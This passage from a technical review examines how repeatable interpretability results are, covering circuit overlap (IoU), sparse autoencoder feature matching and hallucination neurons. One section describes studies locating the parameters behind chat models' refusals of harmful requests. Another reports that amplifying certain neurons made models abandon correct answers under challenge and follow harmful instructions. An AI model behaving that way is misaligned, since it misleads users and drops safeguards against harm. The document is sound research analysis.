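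Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges fluctuate with sampling noise, while the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts. But new datasets have sampling noise too, so this doesn't explain why circuits from new datasets agree better than circuits from resampled data. The three conditions probably differed in some other way. For the recipient task in Llama, the circuits from resampled data gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of examples, compared with 15% for the circuits from new datasets. The researchers used both an existing dataset and generated examples for this task, so the resamples and the new datasets may have come from different sources. On the other two tasks, resamples and new datasets had similar error rates, but the three conditions still had the same order of agreement. This could be explained by the new datasets being larger, since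 they would then have less noise.

The 0.56 is therefore not an upper limit for the 0.79. To find that limit, the researchers would have to draw repeat samples of the same size and from the same source as the new datasets.

A highly repeatable circuit can also be inaccurate. Circuits for the verb task in Llama had a mean IoU of 0.80 across new datasets, but their outputs differed from the full model's on 77% of examples.

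### Why the scores vary

Méloux and colleagues traced much of the instability to the scores of individual edges. They measured the exact effect of ablating each edge in GPT-2 small on each input, and the standard deviation of an edge's effect across inputs was often about half its mean. When they estimated the effects with EAP, a faster approximation, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

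Averaging over many examples reduces this noise but does not remove it near the cutoff. Suppose the standard deviation of each edge's score across examples equals its mean, and one edge's true score is 10% higher than another's. With 100 examples, the weaker edge will have the higher average about a quarter of the time. With 1,000 examples, this happens in about one in 80 samples. A circuit can have many edges whose scores differ by less than 10%, so some edges near the cutoff will keep moving in and out of the circuit from one sample to the next.

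The method settings had an even larger effect. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, the researchers tried seven combinations of scoring method, averaging rule and type of ablation, and compared each circuit with the most typical of the seven. On the later-year task, the lowest IoU was 0.086. The typical circuit had 28 edges, the other had 10, and they shared 3. These two circuits disagreed with the full model about equally often (19% and 20% of examples), so a researcher could not choose between them on accuracy alone. On the recipient task, the lowest IoU was 0.071, from circuits of 6 and 9 edges that shared a single edge.

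They also varied several settings at once for the later-year task in GPT-2 small, which produced 330 circuits. Together, these circuits included only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges. The most common edge was in 92% of the circuits and the fiftieth most common was in 49%, so there was no clear boundary between a stable core and the rest. These frequencies are more informative than one average IoU because they show which edges a researcher can rely on.

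### A less noisy score

A better scoring method can raise repeatability without more data. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) proposes conductance-based edge attribution patching (CEAP), a modified version of EAP-IG. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient between the two inputs of a pair by the total change in the edge's activation. CEAP moves from one input to the other in small steps, multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in activation during that step, and adds up the results.

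In an example adapted from a proof by Wu and colleagues, the activation on edge 1 rises by 1/3, 1 and 1/3 over three steps, while the gradient is 1, 0 and 1. The output changes only in the first and last steps, so the edge's contribution, which is its CEAP score, is 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 0.67. Its EAP-IG score is the total change of 5/3 times the average gradient of 2/3, or 1.11. The activation on edge 2 rises by 1 in each step with a gradient of 1/3, so both methods give it a score of 1. EAP-IG therefore ranks edge 1 higher, although patching edge 2 would change the output more. Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always ranks edges correctly when the output is a sum of separate branches.

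They tested repeatability on the same three tasks as Méloux and colleagues, in two GPT-2 and two Pythia models. For each task, they drew four subsamples of 1,000 without replacement from about 10,000 examples. They found a circuit for each subsample and averaged the IoU over the six pairs of circuits, at many circuit sizes. CEAP's average was higher than EAP-IG's or about the same.

A method could score well on this test by always returning the same circuit, whatever the task, so the paper also reports faithfulness. CEAP's circuits were about as faithful as EAP-IG's, with no consistent improvement, so CEAP's main benefit is that a second sample gives a more similar circuit.

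### Mixed prompt templates

Wu and colleagues ran these tests separately for each prompt template, because different templates activated different circuits. In GPT-2 small, they found a circuit for each of 1,000 examples of subject–verb agreement. The examples followed templates such as "The [noun] from the [nouns]" and "The [nouns] that the [noun]". The circuits fell into two groups, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them.

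If a dataset mixes such templates, its repeatability can be high but misleading. Suppose half the examples depend on one set of 100 neurons and the other half on a different 100. The top 100 for the whole dataset might contain 50 from each set. With enough examples, fresh samples would give nearly the same list every time, although no single example depends on all the neurons on the list. Two datasets with the same templates in different proportions could also produce different lists, even if the model processes each template the same way in both.

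The overlap between templates is sometimes well above zero. In a group of small models for writing code, the mean IoU between circuits for different templates ranged from 0.21 to 0.45, depending on the model and the task. Méloux and colleagues found a higher value, 0.80, for paraphrased prompts. They compared circuits from whole datasets, and averaging over many examples favours edges that matter in most of them. Wu and colleagues compared circuits from single examples, which also include edges specific to one prompt.

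Single-example circuits can depend heavily on the prompt's template, as one pair shows. The circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" had 712 edges, and the circuit for "The teachers the parent" had 754. They shared 164 edges, for an IoU of 0.126. With the first prompt's circuit, the model favoured the wrong verb on the second prompt, but the second prompt's circuit preserved most of the model's preference for the right verb on the first. The IoU is the same in both directions, so it could not have been used to predict this difference.

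### Repeatability and sample size

In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) measured repeatability directly in vision transformers, which split an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. They looked for circuits, the sets of edges that the model needs to recognise a class of object, such as a church or a golf ball. For each class, they found 20 circuits, each from a different set of 128 images.

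Circuits for the same class had an IoU of 0.6 to 0.8. About a third of the edges (34.5%) appeared in at least 90% of the runs for a class. Edges from attention heads were the least stable.

The researchers repeated this with 8, 16, 32 and 64 images. Repeatability rose with every increase in sample size, up to the largest sample of 128. An overlap between two datasets of 50 examples therefore can't be compared with repeatability measured on samples of 500. A researcher who compares a large dataset with a small one should cut the large one to the size of the small one, or measure repeatability separately for each and use the upper limit above.

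Żukowska and colleagues interpret the remaining variation as redundancy, meaning that several partly overlapping circuits can do the same job. Sampling noise probably explains part of the variation, because the overlap was still rising at 128 images. Their method could also contribute, because it removes edges one at a time and each removal affects which edges seem important afterwards, so a small early difference between two runs can grow.

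They also compared classes using only the edges that appeared in all 20 runs. These core sets overlapped much more between breeds of dog than between dogs and unrelated objects. Requiring an edge to appear in every run removes many edges that appeared in one sample by chance. It also discards edges that matter but are near the cutoff, and more of them with every additional run.

### Safety regions from ten datasets

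*Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for a "safety region", a group of parameters that controls whether a chat model refuses harmful requests. If such a region exists, developers could freeze it while training the model for other purposes. The researchers argue that a real safety region should be the same whichever harmful questions are in the dataset.

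They tested four published methods on models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. SNIP & Wanda, which they treat as one method with two scores, selects individual weights. SNIP scores a weight by its effect on the model's prediction error, and Wanda by its effect on the output of its layer. SafeNeuron selects rows and columns of weight matrices that have a large effect for every harmful question in the dataset. NLSR trains small add-on matrices to make the model safer and selects the largest weights in a simplified version of those matrices. SafeLayer selects a run of consecutive layers.

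For each of the first three methods, they used ten datasets of 128, 200 or 2,000 examples. One came from the source that the method's inventors had used, and the other nine were samples from a public collection of harmful questions. They calculated the ten-way IoU of the resulting sets. They then removed every unit that the same method also selected on harmless questions, and calculated it again:

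| Method | Ten-way IoU | Ten-way IoU after removal |
|---|---|---|
| SNIP | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR, Llama and Qwen | 0.39–0.45 | 0.08–0.09 |
| NLSR, Mistral | 0.01 | 0.001 |

An attempt to reproduce SafeLayer's results failed. SafeLayer's first stage worked on all ten datasets and showed that models begin to separate harmful from harmless questions in their middle layers. The second stage finds the exact layers by scaling their weights and counting how often the model refuses harmless questions that sound harmful, such as how to kill a Python process. The refusal counts did not match the published ones, and different datasets gave different layers.

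Li and colleagues conclude that the methods find patterns specific to each dataset rather than a region that is independent of the data. They note that an ideal method would have an IoU of exactly 1. With 128 or 200 examples per dataset, sampling noise would keep the IoU below 1 even if such a region existed.

Ten-way values also look low because of how IoU is calculated, regardless of any link to safety. The ten-way IoU can never exceed the IoU of any pair, because every unit in all ten sets is also in both sets of the pair, and the pair's union is no larger than the union of all ten. In the earlier example of ten sets with 800 of their 1,000 neurons in common, the ten-way IoU can be 0.29 while the pairwise IoU is 0.67.

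The average pairwise IoU has a higher minimum for SNIP and Wanda because their sets are all the same size. It reaches that minimum when each weight outside the common core belongs to three or four of the ten sets. SNIP's lowest ten-way IoU, 0.28, implies an average pairwise IoU of at least 0.49, and Wanda's lowest, 0.55, implies at least 0.72. Ten random sets that each contained 9% of the weights would have a ten-way IoU below one in a billion, so these methods clearly find many of the same weights on every dataset.

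It is less clear whether those weights are specific to safety. For SafeNeuron in Llama-2-7B, removing the units for harmless questions lowered the ten-way IoU from 0.62 to 0.16. A fall that large is possible only if at least 88% of the units common to all ten sets were also in the harmless set. The stable part of the region therefore consists mostly of units that the model also uses for ordinary questions. This makes sense, because a model has to process a question's meaning before it can refuse it.

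### The differently sourced dataset

Li and colleagues also added the datasets one at a time and recalculated the overlap at each step. They report results for SafeNeuron in Llama-3-8B after removal, where the ten-way IoU was 0.19. When they added one of the nine datasets from the public collection last, the IoU fell by only 3.3%, so the overlap seemed to have settled. When they reversed the order and added the differently sourced dataset last, the IoU fell by 23.7%.

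The nine datasets from the public collection had an IoU of about 0.25 by themselves, calculated back from the 0.19, so most of the gap between 0.19 and a perfect 1 was already present among samples from a single source. Sampling noise and the number of datasets can explain that part of the gap, and neither is evidence that safety depends on different units for different kinds of harmful question.

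The source does make a difference. Every pair that included the differently sourced dataset had an IoU at least 0.10 lower than every other pair. The other 36 pairs measure repeatability within one source, so the gap is more than sampling noise. With only one dataset from elsewhere, it is unclear whether any new source would have the same effect or whether this one is unusual. NLSR's ten datasets all came from the same collection, so a different source can't explain its value of 0.01 in Mistral.

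The researchers also made datasets that each covered one kind of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime. With SNIP and Wanda, sets overlapped more when the questions were closer in meaning, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.77. These correlations come from only ten pairs of categories, and SNIP's were not significant in the smaller Llama model. For SafeNeuron, with 12 categories, the correlations were only 0.12 to 0.28. The content of the questions seems to affect which weights SNIP and Wanda select, but to influence SafeNeuron's sets less.

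Li and colleagues offer several explanations besides the absence of a safety region. The methods may not be good enough to find one. The relevant circuitry may be spread through the model and change with the input. The region may have no precise boundary, or other neurons may take over when developers freeze the ones they found. A region with a fuzzy boundary fits the overlaps before removal well, since different samples would share a large core and differ at the edges. The study measured only overlap, so its results don't distinguish between these explanations. Freezing only the common core and training the model further would show whether the core is enough to preserve refusals.

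### Thresholds for stability

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean pairwise IoU is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap resamples. Of the eight combinations of task and model in their results, only GPT-2 small on the verb task meets this criterion.

The same threshold is much stricter for small sets than for large ones. An IoU of 0.8 requires two sets of equal size to share 89% of their units, and a small set can't lose even one:

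| Units in each set | Most units that can differ | IoU at that point | IoU with one more different |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 33 | 3 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 11 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

In the comparison of method settings, Méloux and colleagues' circuits had between 3 and 33 edges, so some of their low overlap values may come from one or two edges near the cutoff. Large sets can pass too easily because they overlap by chance. Two random sets that each contain 90% of a pool have an IoU of about 0.82.

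A threshold for pairs also can't be applied to a larger group of sets. If ten sets share only a common core of units, a pairwise IoU of 0.8 corresponds to a ten-way IoU of 0.44. All of Wanda's ten-way values before removal are above 0.44, so its sets may be stable by the pairwise threshold even though Li and colleagues call the overlap low to moderate.

When comparing datasets, repeatability only has to be high enough to reveal the difference between them. If two fresh samples of the same dataset have an IoU of 0.6 and samples of different datasets have an IoU of 0.1, the difference is clear, although neither dataset would pass the 0.8 threshold. If those values are 0.85 and 0.82, both datasets would pass, but the researcher would need many samples to show that they differ.

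## When different units can do the same job

Two lists from similar data can disagree because of sampling noise, but also because a model may have several neurons that carry the same information. IoU counts two neurons as different whenever their labels differ. If a selection method keeps one such neuron on dataset A and another on dataset B, the overlap falls even though both neurons carry the same information.

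### A sparse classifier and two similar neurons

The problem is most severe with sparse probing, in which a classifier multiplies each neuron's activation by a weight and adds up the results. If the total is high, the classifier predicts, for example, that the model's answer is wrong. Training minimizes the prediction error plus a penalty, usually an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values.

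Suppose neurons P and Q always have the same activation, and the classifier predicts best when their weights add up to 2. Weights of 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 0 and 2 all give the same predictions and the same penalty of 2, so the choice between them is arbitrary. Now suppose Q's activation is always 1% larger than P's. A weight of 1.98 on Q alone has the same effect as a weight of 2 on P alone, but a smaller penalty, so training puts all the weight on Q. If P's activation is 1% larger on another dataset, training puts all the weight on P, and the sets of neurons selected on the two datasets have an IoU of 0.

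An L2 penalty, which adds up the squares of the weights, instead splits the weight about equally between neurons P and Q. For a total weight of 2, the penalty is 1² + 1² = 2 if they share it equally and 2² = 4 if one neuron has all of it.

In a large model, the effect can account for a lot of disagreement. Suppose a model has 100 groups of four nearly identical neurons, and on each dataset the classifier keeps one neuron from each group at random. The lists from two datasets will share 25 neurons on average, the overlap the researcher found, even though both lists carry the same information.

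Measuring repeatability may not reveal the problem. If the choice within each group changes from sample to sample, two samples of dataset A also share only about 25 neurons, so the researcher can see that her lists are unstable. But if P's activation is consistently larger on dataset A and Q's on dataset B, each dataset gives the same list every time, and the low overlap between the two lists looks like a real difference in how the model works.

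Real neurons are rarely exact copies, and a classifier may keep several similar ones because each adds a little information. *Employing an Adjusted Stability Measure for Multi-Criteria Model Fitting on Data Sets* (2021) reports that common selection methods, including regression with an L1 penalty, failed to keep just one of a group of similar variables. Attribution patching scores each neuron separately, so two neurons with the same activations and the same effect on the output get the same score, and both can be selected. Neurons with the same activations can still have different effects, because each adds its own pattern to the residual stream.

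### The original hallucination neurons

*H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) looks for neurons that predict hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements by a language model. The researchers asked six models general-knowledge questions from the TriviaQA collection, ten times each, and kept 1,000 questions that a model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly.

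For each neuron, they divided the size of what it added to the residual stream by the size of its whole layer's output, and averaged this ratio over the answer's words. They then trained a classifier with an L1 penalty to recognize wrong answers from these averages. The neurons with positive weights, which they called H-neurons, made up less than 0.1% of the neurons in every model.

The classifier also worked on other questions. In Gemma-3-4B, it was right about 77% of the time on new TriviaQA questions and 71–72% of the time on web-search questions (NQ-Open), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and questions about invented things. Classifiers with the same number of random neurons were right 56–62% of the time. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, the H-neurons did worse than random ones on questions about invented things.

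Gao and colleagues also multiplied the H-neurons' activations by factors between 0 and 3. Larger factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, abandon correct answers when challenged and follow harmful instructions. The researchers conclude that these neurons promote compliance with the user in general. They did not search each of the other question sets separately for H-neurons, so their results don't show whether they would have found the same neurons in each case.

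### The same search on three question sets

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search separately on TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open. In Gemma 3 4B, which has 348,160 neurons, they found sets of 10, 8 and 4. They then checked how firmly the data determined each set:

| Question set | Neurons selected | Neurons with a correlated partner | Mean IoU between resamples | Also selected with an L2 penalty |
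|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 1 |
| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 2 |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0 |

A partner is a neuron outside the selected set whose correlation with the selected neuron is above 0.7 or below −0.7. In total, 19 of the 22 selected neurons had a partner. For the last column, the researchers trained the classifier again with an L2 penalty and selected the same number of neurons, choosing those with the largest weights. The two selected sets were almost entirely different, as one would expect if the L1 penalty keeps one neuron from each correlated group and the L2 penalty spreads the weight over the group.

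Two neurons with a correlation of 0.7 share only about half their variance, so some of these partners may be poor substitutes. The strongest correlation was 0.97, which is close to a copy. It would also help to know how many randomly chosen neurons have a partner. If nearly all do, the 19 out of 22 reflects a general property of the model's neurons rather than something particular to hallucination.

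The researchers also tested each classifier on the other two question sets. They measured performance with the AUROC, the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen wrong answer higher than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

| Question sets | Shared neurons | IoU | AUROC, first to second | AUROC, second to first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
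| TriviaQA and BioASQ | 4 | 0.286 | 0.868 | 0.626 |
| TriviaQA and NQ-Open | 1 | 0.077 | 0.721 | 0.684 |
| BioASQ and NQ-Open | 0 | 0 | 0.646 | 0.809 |

Sharing even one neuron is statistically significant by the hypergeometric test, because the sets are tiny and the pool is large. Resampling gives an upper limit on the overlap to expect. If the sets keep their sizes, two resamples of TriviaQA share up to about 6.4 neurons and two resamples of BioASQ share up to about 6.5, so TriviaQA and BioASQ could share at most about 6.5. They share 4, roughly 60% of that limit. TriviaQA and NQ-Open share 1 of a possible 4 or so. Sampling noise therefore explains part of the low overlap, but probably not all of it.

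All six transfers were better than guessing, but the overlap in selected neurons did not predict how well they worked. BioASQ and NQ-Open have no selected neurons in common, yet the NQ-Open classifier had an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ. The best and worst transfers were both between TriviaQA and BioASQ, the pair with the most overlap.

The transferred classifiers would still need adjustment before use. The BioASQ classifier ranked the answers in the other two sets moderately well, but its original cutoff between "right" and "wrong" was in the wrong place for them, so it did no better than guessing.

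### A study where transfer mostly failed

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, conclude instead that different kinds of knowledge involve different hallucination neurons. They tested six domains and five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Their classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.783 on the domain they were trained for and 0.563 on other domains. The equivalent averages for Cavus and colleagues' three question sets are 0.83 and 0.73.

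The two studies differ in what they asked the models to do. Cavus and colleagues used three sets of factual questions with free-form answers. Only one of Vaddi and Vaddi's domains was like this:

| Domain | Task | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Answer a trivia question | Free text |
| Law | Identify the holding of a court case | One of five options |
| Finance | Judge the sentiment of a sentence | One of three labels |
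| Science | Answer a school science question | One of four options |
| Morality | Judge an action | One of two labels |
| Code | Detect a security flaw | One of two labels |

They counted any wrong answer as a hallucination, including when the model labelled a neutral financial sentence as positive. Inventing a fact and choosing the wrong label may well depend on different neurons, even within a single field.

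The form of the answer could also explain which transfers worked best. The average AUROC was 0.698 from law to science and 0.722 from science to law, far above the overall average of 0.563. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that both fields require structured reasoning, but law and science are also the only two domains with multiple-choice questions. Rewriting the science questions to require free-form answers would help separate the two explanations. Morality and code both have two labels and transferred poorly, which seems to count against the format explanation. But the code classifiers had little to transfer, since their AUROC was only 0.585 on code itself.

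Some transfers were much worse than guessing. In Nemotron, a 4-billion-parameter model, the code classifier had an AUROC of 0.210 on moral questions. The researchers take this as evidence that the same neurons predict errors in one domain and correct answers in the other. A bias toward one answer could also produce such a low score. Suppose a model says "yes" too often on code, so that "yes" is usually wrong there, and "no" too often on moral questions, so that "yes" is usually right. A neuron that is active when the model is about to say "yes" would then predict errors on code and correct answers on moral questions, even if it had nothing to do with hallucination.

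Other differences may matter too. Cavus and colleagues removed ambiguous cases by keeping only questions that the model got right all ten times or wrong all ten times, while Vaddi and Vaddi labelled each question from a single answer. They also tested different models, and some of their test sets were small, with only 26 moral questions for Llama.

Vaddi and Vaddi do not report the overlap between domains, so their evidence that the domains use different neurons comes from the transfer results. When they trained each classifier on the same data with five random seeds, the resulting sets of neurons had a mean IoU of only 0.467, so a low overlap between domains would also have been weak evidence.

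### What classifier transfer shows

When a classifier works on a second dataset, its neurons carry information about errors there too, but the errors on the two datasets may have different causes. For example, a neuron that responds to rare names could predict errors on both trivia and biomedical questions, because models know less about rare things. The model might fail in a different way on each dataset, and the neuron might not contribute to either failure.

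A classifier can also fail to transfer even when the two datasets' sets of neurons are identical. Suppose the classifiers for two datasets both use only neurons P and Q, with weights of 1 and −1 on the first dataset and −1 and 1 on the second. The IoU is 1, but the two classifiers rank the answers in opposite orders. If each has an AUROC of 0.8 on its own dataset, it has an AUROC of 0.2 on the other.

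Changing the neurons' activations tests more directly whether they cause errors, and the results so far are weak. Vaddi and Vaddi set the selected neurons to zero in three models, and the rate of wrong answers changed by 0.2 percentage points, which was not significant. Cavus and colleagues did the same for TriviaQA in Gemma 3 4B, and the share of correct answers fell from 49.6% to 47.2%. Setting random neurons from the same layers to zero lowered it to 48.2%.

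Cavus and colleagues take the fall in the share of correct answers as confirmation that the neurons have a causal effect. But if these neurons produced false answers, removing them should have raised that share. They acknowledge that they did not check whether removing the neurons simply made the model less capable.

Researchers could test whether correlated neurons are interchangeable by replacing each selected neuron in the classifier with its correlated partner. If the AUROC stays the same, the partners carry the same information. They could then set the partners to zero and see whether the output changes as it does when the selected neurons are set to zero. Cavus and colleagues propose a similar comparison for future work.

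### Giving credit for similar units

Statisticians have developed overlap measures that give credit for similar units. Bommert and Rahnenführer (2020), in *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features*, compared several for choosing variables such as genes, many of which rise and fall together. For two sets with a and b units, of which s are in both, the measure they recommend is

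(s + c − E) / (√(ab) − E),

where c is the credit for similar units and E is the average of s + c for random sets of the same sizes. To find c, one counts the units found only in the first set that have a similar partner among those found only in the second, does the same in the other direction, and takes the smaller count. Two units are similar if their correlation, ignoring its sign, is at least some threshold. Bommert and Rahnenführer used 0.9.

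The researcher's lists share 25 neurons, and each has 75 that the other lacks. Suppose 50 of the 75 on list A have a similar partner on list B, and 40 of the 75 on list B have one on list A. The credit is then 40. If random lists score 5 on average, the result is (25 + 40 − 5) / (100 − 5), or 0.63. Without the credit, the result would be 0.24, which is Kuncheva's index for these lists.

Taking the smaller count prevents one neuron from being counted many times. If 30 neurons on list A are all similar to the same neuron on list B, the result is 1. An older measure averages the two counts and would give 15.5, even though list B has only one neuron similar to those 30.

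However, the result depends on the threshold. Most of the hallucination neurons could receive credit at a threshold of 0.7 if their partners appeared on the other list, but fewer could at 0.9. A researcher can report the measure at several thresholds, but no threshold is correct for every purpose. The calculation also takes longer because there is no general formula for E. Bommert and Rahnenführer estimated it from 10,000 random pairs of sets.

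The correlation between two neurons can differ between datasets. A neuron that responds to years and one that responds to any number would be strongly correlated on history questions, where most numbers are years, but not on arithmetic problems. A classifier could therefore use either neuron in place of the other only on the history questions. The researcher should calculate the correlations on both datasets and count a pair as a match only if it passes the threshold on both.

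Two sets can also carry the same information even if no neuron in one closely matches a neuron in the other. Suppose neurons P and Q are uncorrelated and have equal variance, neuron R's activation is P + Q, and neuron S's is P − Q. You can compute P and Q from R and S, so the sets {P, Q} and {R, S} are equivalent. But the correlation between any neuron in one set and any neuron in the other is only about 0.71 in absolute value. A measure that matches neurons whose absolute correlation exceeds a threshold would therefore treat the sets as fully matched at a threshold of 0.7 and completely unmatched at 0.9. Bommert and Rahnenführer note that no existing stability measure recognizes equivalent sets in general.

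### Matching features from different autoencoders

Neuron labels usually refer to one model, but they can remain useful after further training. Cavus and colleagues compared Gemma 3 4B with MedGemma, a medical model from the same family, and found that three neurons appeared in both Gemma's TriviaQA set and MedGemma's BioASQ set (IoU = 0.23).

A feature label refers to a feature in one sparse autoencoder. A researcher who uses two separately trained autoencoders first has to work out which features correspond, even if both autoencoders describe the same layer of the same model.

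Researchers usually match features by the cosine similarity of their directions, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. Suppose one autoencoder has features F1 and F2, the other has G1 and G2, and their cosine similarities are:

| | G1 | G2 |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| F2 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Both F1 and F2 are most similar to G1. One-to-one matching can pair only one of them with G1, and it chooses the pairs with the highest total similarity. Pairing F1 with G2 and F2 with G1 gives a total of 1.65, while the alternative gives 1.00. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best matching efficiently, even for thousands of features.

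In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) used this method on autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched features twice, once by the decoder directions that rebuild the activations and once by the encoder directions that determine when a feature is active. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same counterpart and both similarities were at least 0.7.

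Two autoencoders with about 33,000 features each, trained on one layer of the small model Pythia 160M, shared only 42% of their features. Two with 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Since the autoencoders in each pair are the same size, these percentages correspond to IoUs of 0.27 and 0.18. Two lists of important features from different autoencoders could therefore overlap little even if they came from the same dataset.

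The choice of matching method made little difference, because most features' one-to-one match was also the most similar feature in the other autoencoder. The autoencoders shared fewer features when their dictionaries were larger and more when they trained for longer. An older type of autoencoder with an L1 penalty gave more consistent features than the newer TopK type, which keeps a fixed number of features active. Many unmatched features had clear meanings, so an interpretable feature in one autoencoder may be missing from another.

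### How similar is similar enough

When two dictionaries are the same size, one-to-one matching gives every feature a partner, even if the match is poor. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B trained on 5 million tokens with ones trained on 500 million. For one type of autoencoder, matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave the same counterpart for 67% of features, but only 2% also had similarities above 0.7. When the smaller training set was 50 million tokens, those figures rose to 83% and 29%.

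In one matched pair with a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, one feature responded to medical topics and the other to mathematical expressions and code. The autoencoders rebuilt the model's activations almost equally well, so good reconstruction is not evidence that two autoencoders have the same features.

Even a similarity of 0.7 may be too low to show that two features have the same effect. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) removed a feature from a vision model, then separately removed the matching feature found by another autoencoder, and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most 25% of the squared size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches.

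Li also derives how much two features differ at the layer where the autoencoder operates. The relative squared difference between what they add to the activations is

1 + r² − 2rcρ,

where c is the cosine similarity of their directions, ρ measures how closely their activations agree across the image, and r is the ratio of their overall activation sizes. If c is 0.7, this is at least 0.51, even when the two features are active in exactly the same places. To bring it down to 0.25, c has to be at least 0.87. Identical directions are not enough either. If c and r are both 1 but ρ is 0.8, the difference is 0.4.

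A test with the same 25% limit at this layer correctly predicted whether the output would change in the same way for nearly 99% or more of pairs. By this standard, many features that other studies count as shared would not be interchangeable.

### When one feature splits into several

One-to-one matching works poorly when the dictionaries have different sizes. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) discusses an earlier example involving base64, a way of writing computer data as text. A small autoencoder had one feature for base64 text, while a larger one had three, for letters, digits and encoded characters. At most one of the three can be matched to the small autoencoder's feature, so the other two look new. If all 100 features on one list split into three like this, the other list would have 300 features and the IoU could not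 exceed 0.33.

Features can also combine. In another example from Leask and colleagues, a small autoencoder has three features for colours and three for shapes, so a blue square activates two of them. A larger autoencoder instead has nine features, one for each combination of colour and shape. A blue square then activates only one, and training rewards having few active features.

Splitting and combining also affect comparisons between datasets that use a single autoencoder. Suppose dataset A is about blue squares and dataset B is about blue circles. The small autoencoder gives the sets {blue, square} and {blue, circle}, with an IoU of 0.33. The large one gives {blue square} and {blue circle}, with an IoU of 0. The model and the data are the same, so the difference in IoU comes entirely from dictionary size.

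To compare dictionaries of different sizes, Leask and colleagues link every pair of features whose cosine similarity is above a threshold and treat each connected group as a unit. This handles the base64 example well, because one feature is linked to three. It works less well for colours and shapes, because "blue" is linked to "blue square", which is linked to "square", which is linked to "red square", and so on until all 15 features are in one group.

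The groups also depend on the threshold. If the directions for "blue" and "square" are perpendicular and contribute equally to "blue square", the similarity of "blue square" to each is about 0.71, so raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.75 removes both links. Leask and colleagues chose 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for a Gemma model based on exploratory analysis.

A feature can also be unmatched because the other dictionary missed its information altogether, rather than because of splitting or combining. In GPT-2, adding features from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one tended to improve the smaller one's reconstruction of the activations when those features had no counterpart above 0.7 similarity.

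### Different features for the same region

Two autoencoders can also divide the same information differently, much as the neuron sets {P, Q} and {P + Q, P − Q} do. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders, each with different starting weights, on one layer of GPT-2. Of the features, 52% reappeared in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

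Individually, the unstable features had little in common from one training run to the next, but together they occupied much the same region of the model's activation space every time. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with 100 artificial features, 20 of which were different mixtures of the same two directions. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost every time, but the features they learned for the group of 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The shared region was real, but the training objective did not determine how to divide it into features. The researchers note that unstable features can arise this way, but that not all of them necessarily do.

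The unstable features in GPT-2 were active less often than the stable ones and tended to respond to particular word fragments or punctuation. Removing them affected the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many. Lists of the most important features may therefore be more consistent between autoencoders than whole dictionaries.

A researcher can check whether her result depends on the autoencoder without matching features between autoencoders. She can use one autoencoder to find the important features for each dataset and compute the IoU of the two sets, then repeat this with several other autoencoders of the same size and type. The feature labels will differ each time, but she only needs to compare the IoUs. Repeating the comparison with smaller and larger dictionaries would show how much the overlap depends on feature splitting.

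## Does high overlap show a shared mechanism?

Suppose the researcher compares two other datasets and finds 80 shared neurons instead of 25, for an IoU of 0.67. She would like to conclude that the model handles both datasets by the same mechanism. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. Each list contains the neurons that matter on its dataset.
2. The lists overlap more than a suitable baseline would predict.
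3. A neuron on both lists does the same job on both datasets.
4. The shared neurons carry the behaviour on both datasets and connect in the same way.

The four premises cover the parts, their functions and their connections, so the conclusion follows if all of them are true. But the IoU depends only on which labels appear on the lists. It can help test the second premise, assuming the first is true, but it doesn't measure what the neurons do or how they connect.

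### Whether the selected neurons matter

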